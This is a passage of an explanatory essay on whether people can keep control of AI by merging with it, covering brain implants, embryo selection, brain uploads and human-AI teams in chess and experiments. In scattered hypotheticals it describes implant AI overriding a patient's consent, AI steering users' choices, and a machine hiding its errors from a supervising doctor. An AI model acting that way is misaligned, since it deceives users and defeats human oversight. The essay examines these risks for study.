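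The evidence is better for implants that only carry out a person's commands. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) reanalysed data from a paralysed man whose implant read his motor cortex and moved his hand by stimulating the muscles. He had rated how responsible he felt for each movement, and earlier work had found that signals in his motor cortex varied with the ratings. So the feeling of being in charge has measurable traces in the brain, and a device that can read such traces might one day learn to produce them.

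When an interface works well, users stop treating it as a separate thing. *Consent in flux* (2026) describes interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. By about her second day of training with a robotic arm, one woman was saying "I moved my arm." Users also tended to blame themselves for the device's mistakes, and one recalled getting cross with himself for not concentrating. *Consent in flux* takes this as a sign that the device has become part of the person as she experiences herself. This weakens the user's control, because someone who mistakes the machine's errors for her own will not think of correcting the machine. Users can more easily suspect a clumsier device. *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reports a test of a headset on seven people. All of them felt only partial or low control, and one wondered whether the computer had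 sometimes acted instead.

People also differ in how they experience an implant. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports on the first human trial of an implant that gave patients forecasts about their illness. One patient said "it became me" and that she had found herself through it, while another's experience was at the opposite extreme. The first woman may really have gained control over her life, since she said she could now decide things without worrying about what might happen. Tesink and colleagues therefore distinguish the sense of agency from actual agency, which is the capacity to act. A patient with Parkinson's disease may move much better with an implant and still feel alienated from it. Conversely, a person merged with an AI could feel fully in charge while the AI chose for her.

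### Who else can reach the brain

Joining a brain to an AI also gives other people access to that brain. The surgeon and the technician decide where the implant reads and writes, the maker can change its software, and a state could force the maker to cooperate. An intruder who broke into the maker's systems might reach every customer at once. niplav also cites a 2020 analysis of how brain interfaces might help sustain a lasting worldwide dictatorship.

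The limits of current devices reduce the danger somewhat. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) stress that no system can read arbitrary thoughts. One decoder, trained on hours of a person's brain scans, produces only rough paraphrases of the words that person has in mind. But a device can influence people without reading their thoughts accurately, and Desmurget's team produced wishes without any decoder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry that systems acting within milliseconds could steer a user's choice towards someone else's benefit before the user is aware of choosing.

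Bhattacharjee and colleagues take their remedy from the law on doctors and lawyers. A client cannot easily check what her lawyer does with her secrets, so the law makes the lawyer a fiduciary, someone who must act in her interest. The researchers want brain-interface AI to be bound by the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. They would build these duties into the technology, partly through what they call a guardian model, and back them with legislation and oversight bodies.

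This seems a good way to stop a company from selling influence over its customers' choices, because a court could punish the company. It helps less against an AI that goes wrong in a way its maker did not intend. Making the model itself loyal is the old problem of getting an AI system to pursue the right aims. Enforcement is also hard, because a user who cannot tell an implanted wish from her own will not know she has grounds for complaint. Someone else would need to inspect a record of what the device stimulated and when, and the AI must be unable to alter that record.

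Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient with depression who agrees to an implant that will steady her mood much as her medication did. After some months, its learning algorithm starts to stimulate her brain's reward circuits instead. This prevents a depressive episode, but it also makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Her doctor could switch the device off, but may learn of the change only after it has happened.

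Whether the device has wronged her depends on whether she and the device are one agent or two. If they are two, and if a device of this kind can count as a moral agent, it has gone beyond her consent and infringed her rights. If they are one, it has not, because people normally hold rights against others, and the euphoria is like a memory that pops into her head. They may also be a hybrid, sometimes acting as one agent and sometimes as two, in which case it is hard to say whether the device has wronged her. She could still have a claim against a human who misused the device. But the complete merger that Musk hoped for, in which the AI is the person, would leave her with no rights against the AI.

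### The shrinking human share

Even a loyal and secure AI would outgrow the brain attached to it. In 2005 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that merging was pointless, because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine. Ray Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, had conceded in 2001 that this would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades.

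Suppose the machine part starts out equal to the brain and doubles in capacity every year. After ten years the brain supplies about one part in a thousand of the total capacity, and after twenty years about one part in a million. niplav expects the human part to become a bottleneck well before then, which would give competitors a reason to leave it out.

But a part that does little of the computing can still have much of the control. The slow selecting function that Wu and colleagues measured directs a brain that takes in far more information than that function handles. niplav considers a similar design, in which the human does the long-term planning and the AI makes only short-term plans. A tiny human part could steer a huge machine if the machine reliably carried out its decisions and supplied the information needed to make them. De Garis's point is therefore most serious when combined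 with the earlier ones, where the AI has its own aims and can also rewrite the human part.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns the worry about a small human part into a model. Let Φ be the processing capacity of the brain, and let F be the flow of information between brain and machine that a decision requires. The capacity for authentic consent, meaning decisions that are really the person's own, is some function g that rises with both. The brain has to handle the flow, so F cannot exceed Φ, and therefore:

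consent capacity = g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The machine's capacity does not appear on the right-hand side, so the person's ability to consent to what the machine does has the same upper limit however large the machine becomes. Kitamura's solution is to add brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise Φ, though at a growing risk to the person's identity.

The result depends on Kitamura's explicit assumption that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. The added tissue meets this condition because it counts as part of the brain, but it is not obvious why new tissue in a dish should share the user's values any more than a chip does.

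In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, uses it easily and trusts it without question. If they are right, an AI system that a person used in the same way would be part of her mind too, so it would count toward the human share instead of reducing it. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature.

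A notebook can plausibly count as part of its owner's mind, but this is less reassuring about control than it first seems. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it. If someone else rewrote a page each night, Otto would still carry the book, trust it, and walk to whatever address it contained. By the original criteria, the notebook might still be part of his mind, even though another person would be choosing where he goes. Something can therefore be part of a person's mind without being under that person's control, and unquestioning trust in it makes it easier for others to use.

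### Replacing one function at a time

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argued that someone who replaced enough of her brain with AI components might end her own life and leave a different being in her place. If a person is her living brain, replacing the brain destroys her. Some philosophers hold that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in another material. But enhancement is meant to change the pattern, and nobody has said how much change a person can survive. Schneider does not claim to know the answer, and she thinks people should be very cautious about risking their lives on one.

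Gradual change is the hardest case for both views. A woman might hand over one function a year to an AI. First she lets it remember names and appointments, then do her arithmetic, then judge whether people are lying to her. Later it forecasts the results of her choices, then selects what she pays attention to. In the last year it takes over weighing one aim against another. Each step is small, and each new part is always available, easy to use and trusted.

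On the extended-mind view, the woman still exists at the end, and her mind has moved into new material. Schneider could reply that she may have ceased to exist along the way, though not in any particular year. One problem for the extended-mind view is that nothing that made her choices in the first year still makes them in the last. But Schneider's reply must account for the fact that people change enormously between childhood and old age, and hardly anyone thinks they die of it. The fact that the change came in small steps therefore does not by itself show whether she survived or was replaced.

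We may not need to decide between them to answer the question of control. Control depends at each step on whether the part of her that remains could notice a bad replacement and reverse it. She can check an AI that remembers her appointments, because its mistakes will make her miss them. An AI that does her forecasting is harder to check, but she can still compare its forecasts with what happens. Once the AI weighs her aims, it also supplies the standard by which she would judge the change, so she will probably approve of it.

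*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) discusses a patient who faced a version of this problem, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator put him in a lasting manic state that medication could not control. With the device on, he did not count as competent to consent. One philosopher has suggested that he might have preferred to leave it on because that was when he felt authentic, though this is her interpretation, not his testimony. If his preferences differ with the device on and off, someone has to decide which to follow. His doctors could at least switch the device off and ask him again. A woman who had replaced her judgement piece by piece could not return to an earlier state unless she had preserved one.

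This suggests that anyone who merges gradually should hand over the weighing of aims last or never, and keep every step reversible. Doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculated that people might outsource so many skills to modules without consciousness that they stopped experiencing anything, and that those who did would outcompete those who refused.

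### When only a few people merge

Even if a merged person really is in charge of her AI, that doesn't give people who haven't merged any control. Closed-loop implants already need costly resources and specialised expertise, and Haag and colleagues warn that they could widen existing gaps in health care. niplav thinks any attempt to give people superhuman intelligence would most likely reach only a small group at first. A million merged people would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population.

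To the other 7,999, the merged person would look much like the powerful AI they feared. They could not follow her reasoning, check her plans or easily stop her. She would have a human past and probably some human sympathies, which is an advantage over an unknown machine. But she would also have human rivalries, and niplav fears that such people might become "drunk with power" or fail to cope with what they understood. The first to merge might well be those who own the technology or command an army.

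Wider access would help, but only if people kept separate control of their devices. If a billion people had implants from one maker, all connected to the same AI model, a software update could shift their opinions together, and each person might feel that they had changed their own mind.

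## Genetically enhanced people and uploaded minds

People could also become more capable without attaching themselves to an AI system that someone else trains and updates. Parents could choose or alter genes to make their children more intelligent, or engineers could run a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Either way, the resulting minds would start out human, with human concerns.

Some advocates of enhancement think enhanced people could keep up with AI systems however far those systems advance. Others hope only that smarter people would make better decisions about AI while people still make those decisions. That would take much less enhancement.

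### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and then transfer an embryo to the womb. Embryos from one couple differ because each inherits a different mixture of the parents' genes. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They then add up the estimated effects of an embryo's variants to get its polygenic score, and the parents can pick the embryo with the highest score.

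The expected gain over picking at random is:

gain = m × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, a measure of how widely they vary. The multiplier m is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is likely to exceed the average. It is about 0.56 for 2 embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, so going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about as much as going from 2 to 10.

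Estimates of the gain differ mainly because researchers disagree about s. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, took it to be 7.5 IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and so a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 225. If genes account for half of this variance, and half of the genetic part lies between siblings, a perfect score would give:

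s = √(225 × ½ × ½) = 7.5

Real scores can reflect people's surroundings as well as their biology, because people who are genetically alike also tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains. That part of the score doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same family. UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine reports that a score for educational attainment explained about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

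Comparing siblings removes much of this error. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a sibling study that estimated any such score could explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. With 0.14 in place of the first ½, s falls to about 4, and the best of ten embryos gains at most 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used data from 2016 and 2017, had put this maximum gain at 9 points. The scores then available gave smaller gains, which Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* puts at about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

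Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo tests, now makes a stronger claim, advertising a difference of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out that this is the gap between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten, and that the gain over an average embryo is about 7. The company says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings, which is above the supposed ceiling of 14. Part of the excess may be legitimate, because Nucleus corrects for noise in the ability test it used, which makes genes look less important than they are. However, the advertising industry's watchdog found that the company had not shown it could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group. Nucleus said it would appeal.

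The formula gives these expected gains in IQ points:

| Assumption | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Ceiling from the sibling study | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Nucleus's claimed accuracy | 3 | 7 | 12 |

A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, so nobody can choose among 100 at present. That may change if scientists learn to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought stem-cell eggs and sperm could allow very large changes. *Iterated embryo selection* describes repeating the selection in the laboratory over several generations before anyone is born. In theory this could raise a trait by several standard deviations. But the genetic scores used to choose embryos are based on data from ordinary people,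 and may predict poorly for someone with a combination of variants that nobody has ever had.

Gene editing would change the variants directly, but each has so little effect that editors would have to alter many places in the same embryo. Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, thinks this "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Editing adults would be even harder, since many of the relevant genes act while the brain is forming.

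A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, and will then need years of training before contributing to research or government.

A modest gain could still matter for a whole population. If everyone's expected IQ rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. Four times as many exceptional scientists might well make better decisions about AI, but none would be smarter than the smartest people alive today.

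### From a brain to a program

Uploading, or whole-brain emulation, could in principle go much further. With current methods it would take three steps:

1. *Scanning.* Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of millionths of a millimetre thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. *Reconstruction.* Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
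3. *Simulation.* A computer runs equations for every neuron and connection. The wiring alone does not reveal how strongly each neuron responds, so researchers fit the missing numbers to recordings from living brains.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

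Progress so far depends heavily on the size of the brain:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movement |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole adult brain | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
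| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | The full number of simplified neurons, at 1/120 of real speed |

The human simulation was a test of computing power, and it did not copy anyone's wiring.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, or roughly $86 billion for a human brain. Much of the saving comes from AI. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another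 $7–21 billion. Better software has since brought proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. But the advances in AI that bring uploading closer also speed the arrival of the machines that uploads would have to keep up with.

A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to emulate it. Scientists have had the worm's wiring map for nearly forty years and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. The best model moves convincingly but cannot learn.

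### Fast copies of a trusted person

An upload would be a program, so its owner could copy it and, with fast enough hardware, run it faster than a living brain. For example, someone could train one upload to be an excellent safety researcher, then make fifty copies of it the same day.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that each upload would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, running one upload would cost about $40,000 an hour. These figures are rough, and the memo's author worked them out with the help of an AI model.

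The memo also estimates how fast an upload could run. The computer has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds per step, but the calculations alone take about 11. At five times they would have 20, so an upload could run at perhaps that speed and make decisions at about 50 bits per second instead of 10.

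Copying would help more. The supervisor with 30,000 AI agents had 12 bits a day for each. Fifty uploads of her, each running at five times her speed, would have 3,000 bits a day for each agent, enough for about 500 words of instructions. That would be a real improvement in oversight, but the uploads would need a million chips, while the memo's figures imply that the agents need only 240,000 to 480,000. The supervisors would use at least twice as much hardware as the agents, and a competitor could use the same chips to run more agents.

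Engineers might be able to make uploads that need less computing power by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation, though the memo's author doubts that the network would stay faithful to the person over months or years.

Even the full emulation might not stay faithful, because brains change as they learn. Researchers cannot yet follow individual connections in an intact brain for days, since the microscopes that show them in enough detail work on dead tissue, so they might get the rules of learning slightly wrong. The upload could then pass every test on its first day and develop a different personality over the following year. The memo compares this to the effects of taking a drug for a long time, and suggests that some uploads might be "effectively drunk or insane". If people had chosen her because they trusted her values, they could be relying on fifty copies with the same hidden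 fault.

Whoever owned the chips could also pause, delete or alter her. If she refused an order, the owner could keep restarting her from that morning's copy and trying different arguments until she agreed, and she would not remember the earlier attempts. A human employee can resign and warn the public, but an upload could do neither without the owner's permission. So even if fifty faithful uploads supervised an AI company's systems, the company might still be in charge.

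### Cyborg horses

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uploads and engineered brains would avoid the problem of aligning AI altogether if they came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. That condition looks very hard to meet. The post's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. With AGI's help, uploading might take about another year, because technicians would still have to process tissue and test the method on mice.

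Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the idea that enhanced humans could keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to the book, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. A horse with enough machinery in it could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but nobody would manage to build one by the time racing cars existed, even with a head start of up to twenty years.

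The comparison is persuasive about timing. Someone improving a horse has to keep the animal alive and work around its existing anatomy, while a car designer can start from nothing. Both routes to enhancement have this handicap, because geneticists have to wait for children to grow up and uploaders have to reproduce a brain they do not understand. The comparison does not by itself show that slower people must lose control, since people drive cars much faster than they are, although cars do not have plans of their own.

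Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want humanity to pursue enhancement, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they insist that it cannot replace a halt to AI research. One reason is that a partial understanding of how brains store thoughts might help AI researchers before it helped anyone else. Enhanced scientists could also go to work for AI companies.

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post, takes the opposite view, that there is no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent themselves, and much wiser too. Its author thinks that unenhanced people will lose control soon after AGI arrives, and that AI systems are unlikely to keep sharing human concerns. The author also argues that even obedient systems would not be enough, because cruel people would use them to do far more harm.

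The last point is serious because an AI system that obeys its operators is only as good as they are. But enhancement alone would not solve the problem, since a cruel person with a higher IQ would still be cruel and nobody has a way to measure wisdom. The post's timetable also counts against its plan. Its author guessed that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that people would keep control for about 6, and concluded that on the current path they would lose control before the upgrades were finished. Both plans therefore need AI to slow down, but Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people to solve the problem, while the post's author wants everyone to become a match for the machines.

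A pause would do much more to help people gain better judgement than to help them keep up with AI. A commenter on the post argued that enhanced humans would keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would go on improving while their brains stayed much the same. To keep up after a pause, people would have to improve themselves as fast as AI improved, and would soon be mostly machine. They need to gain better judgement only once, before they make irreversible decisions.

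Even that may require a very long pause. If a worldwide halt had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting the twenty years that today's embryos need to grow up. Uploading might need only a year or so, but that assumes help from an AGI, so people would have to halt development after AI could do the science but before it could take control.

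## What teams of people and machines achieve

People can work in teams with AI systems without surgery, brain scans or a new generation of children, so they have tried this form of merger many times and measured the results. To keep the upper hand over machines more capable than themselves, people need to know whether they still add anything when the machine is the stronger partner. The longest record of such partnerships comes from chess.

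### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player used a PC running chess software. Kasparov called this "Advanced Chess". Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Both computers caught tactical blunders, so Kasparov lost the advantage he normally had from calculating better. The match was short, and the players had little time to consult their machines.

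In 2005 Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. New Savanna (2022), a blog that draws on the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*, gives their ratings as 1,685 and 1,395.

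These are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts Kasparov's rating at 2,795 when he lost to Deep Blue. If Cramton was the player rated 1,685, he was 1,110 points weaker and could expect to score about one point in 600 games against the Kasparov of 1997. Yet he was very good at getting three computers to look deeply into the right positions. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better way of working with it. The result of one tournament could be luck, but it suggests that being good at a task and helping a machine do it are different skills.

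A larger comparison supports the teams less clearly. The computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan collected 850 performances from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He judged the moves with a 2013 chess program. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred move. If people had made no difference, teams would have produced about 50. But teams made slightly larger errors on average than the machines, perhaps because they found the best move more often but made worse mistakes when they missed it. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the teams, because the computers that did best on errors had much more time to calculate.

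### When the person stopped helping

By 2013 Cowen thought the human contribution might be coming to an end. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog, lists four ways a person could help a chess engine, as players call such programs:

- steer its search towards promising moves;
- notice where several engines disagree and have them look harder there;
- decide when a move deserves more time;
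- prepare a trap in the opening moves that the opposing engine is known to play.

People generally find it harder to help chess engines as the engines improve. Cowen reported that in about 2008 the best human-engine teams were still ahead of engines alone in ninety-minute games. By 2013, some people on a computer-chess forum thought the human partner no longer helped at that speed, though a person with a day for each move still did. In games of a minute or less, people had been no help for some time.

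Evidence from the next year was mixed. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament of 30 invited players from freestyle, correspondence and pure computer chess, with ninety minutes a game plus fifteen seconds a move. Anson Williams, an English player, won with a team of helpers, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala finished a point behind him. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* reports that he knew which opening an automatically playing engine would choose, prepared for it and beat the engine, an example of the fourth item on Cowen's list. However, entrants chose their own hardware and programs, so a better computer may explain part of any player's success. People also introduced errors. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* goes through freestyle games in which players entered the wrong move. One moved a rook to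 the wrong square instead of making a capture, which let his opponent keep the queen.

Cowen changed his mind after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he wrote that for now the age of cooperation surely seemed to be over. But he expected people to have a new role once there were several such programs, because someone would have to look into their disagreements. There are now several very strong engines that work on different principles, and they do disagree, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program chooses between them.

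The best human players are now far behind. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts engines at about 3,600. The gap is 718 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

The best human player in history could therefore expect 1.6 per cent of the points, or about three draws in a hundred games. The exact figure is doubtful because few of the games behind these ratings were between a person and an engine. In a reply to a reader, Friedel reported an expert's guess that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games, or 5 per cent of the points.

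A player who would lose nearly every game to an engine might still help it, as Cramton and Stephen did. Correspondence chess is the best place to look for evidence of this, because players have days for each move and the international federation's rules let them use engines.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one position, an opening manual recommended castling, and the engines of the time favored it too because it left White a pawn ahead. But the extra pawn was worthless, since Black could block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endings apart. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that at first seemed to lose a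 piece, and confirmed with a computer that it was sound. In both cases he did the first job on Cowen's list, telling the machine where to look.

Edwards says engines based on neural networks have made this very hard. In the world championship final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn by one square. He believed he could force the next advance, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn. He won the title with only two wins: one came from a clerical error, and a commenter on *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* says the other came from an opponent who quit the tournament. Hans Berliner, an earlier champion, had finished with twelve more wins than losses.

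*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. This limits how much one team's skill can matter against another's. Even if the better team won all the remaining games, it would score 51 per cent, a lead of about 7 Elo points. But these games are between teams, so they can't show how a team would do against an engine playing alone. Another commenter in the same discussion proposed testing this with a match between Edwards, using all his tools, and an unmodified engine run by a novice. Nobody in the discussion could point to a result.

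In chess played at ninety minutes a game, human partners probably stopped helping engines between about 2008 and the mid-2010s. In 2017, people who had days for each move were still finding moves that engines missed, but any help they give now is too small to show in the results. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, go further and call people "unnecessary" in both chess and Go, though they expect people to matter more in running companies and countries.

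### A hundred experiments outside chess

Chess is an unusual task, with fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of work in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and online workers paid for small tasks.

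To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers divided each difference in performance by how widely scores varied. On this scale, called Hedges' g, 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The director of the research centre behind the study told MIT Sloan that this was "our most surprising finding".

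An employer could therefore give its staff an AI system, see their work improve, and not notice that the system would have done better alone.

The averages hide large differences between situations:

| Situation | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
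| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The result for creative work comes from only 34 comparisons and could by itself be due to chance, but the difference in results between creative tasks and choosing tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the machine. But in most of the choosing tasks, the person and the machine each did the whole job, and the person then picked an answer.

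The last two rows matter most for control. People had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied. They used that power well when they were better than the AI at the task, but when they were worse, they made the result worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

One experiment they discuss shows this well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which either the person or the AI would be right if their errors were independent, which is the best that choosing between their answers could achieve:

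| Task | Person | AI | Team | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and the machine's could have scored about 14 or 15 points higher than the better of the two alone. People gained 9 of those points on the bird task. On hotel reviews, where they did little better than a coin toss, they lost 4 points because they rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

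These results may not apply widely. Researchers chose the tasks, and their laboratory set-ups may differ from how people use AI at work. The study also excluded work that a person or an AI can't do alone, which may be where teams are most valuable. It covers AI systems from before mid-2023, which were much weaker than those of 2026. As systems improve, more tasks fall into the last row of the table, where giving the person the final say made results worse. But designers may have found better ways to share the work since then, so we can't assume that teams still lose by the same amount.

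### Overruling a machine that is usually right

Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker partner finds it so hard to help. Suppose a doctor and a machine answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. The machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

machine right, doctor wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or 285 scans

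machine wrong, doctor right: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, or 35 scans

So they disagree on 320 scans, or 32 per cent, and the machine is right in 285 of these, which is 89 per cent. They are both wrong on 15 scans, so no way of choosing between them can get more than 985 right. What the team achieves depends on how it settles disagreements:

| When they disagree | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 700 |
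| Toss a coin | 825 |
| Follow the machine | 950 |
| Always follow whoever is right | 985 |

The doctor can add at most 35 right answers, or 3.5 percentage points. To add any, she has to distinguish the 35 scans on which she is right and the machine is wrong from the 285 on which the reverse is true. If she catches 20 of the machine's 35 errors, she improves on its score only if she wrongly overrules it on fewer than 20 of the 285, or about 7 per cent. She must therefore be able to tell which of her confident answers to believe.

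The task gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the doctor and the machine still disagree on 304 scans, but she is right on only 7 of them. She would spend about as much time on disagreements as before, with only a fifth as much to gain.

Assuming that the doctor's errors are independent of the machine's can make her look more or less useful than she is. If they find the same scans difficult, she will be right on fewer of the machine's mistakes than the assumption implies. She may be right on more of them if she can examine the patient while the machine has only the scan, and a few such cases could be very important. A machine that deceived her would deliberately make its errors where she couldn't detect them.

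Some studies that Vaccaro and colleagues cite found over-reliance, in which people treat the machine's suggestion as a strong guide and look for nothing further. Others found that people ignored good advice because they disliked automation. A team can make both mistakes if its human member accepts the machine's wrong answers and rejects its right ones.

Designers have often tried to improve team performance by having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence. Across the experiments, neither made a significant difference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will supervise stronger machines by reading their explanations, though particular designs may work even if the average effect is not significant.

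Another approach is to divide the work in advance, giving the machine only the parts it does better and the person the rest. A doctor might talk to patients and decide which scans to order, and leave reading the scans to the machine. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their teams did better than either partner alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few results this could easily be chance. A fixed division would also give the doctor fewer chances to catch the machine's mistakes.

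### What accuracy does not measure

Technology companies often promise to keep "humans in the loop". Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out that this assumes people make better decisions than AI, which isn't always true. In the scan example, a doctor who stopped checking and approved every answer would get 950 right. A doctor who checked carefully, overruled the AI on 100 scans and was right about 30 of them would get only 910, so a hospital that judged doctors by accuracy alone would reward the first doctor.

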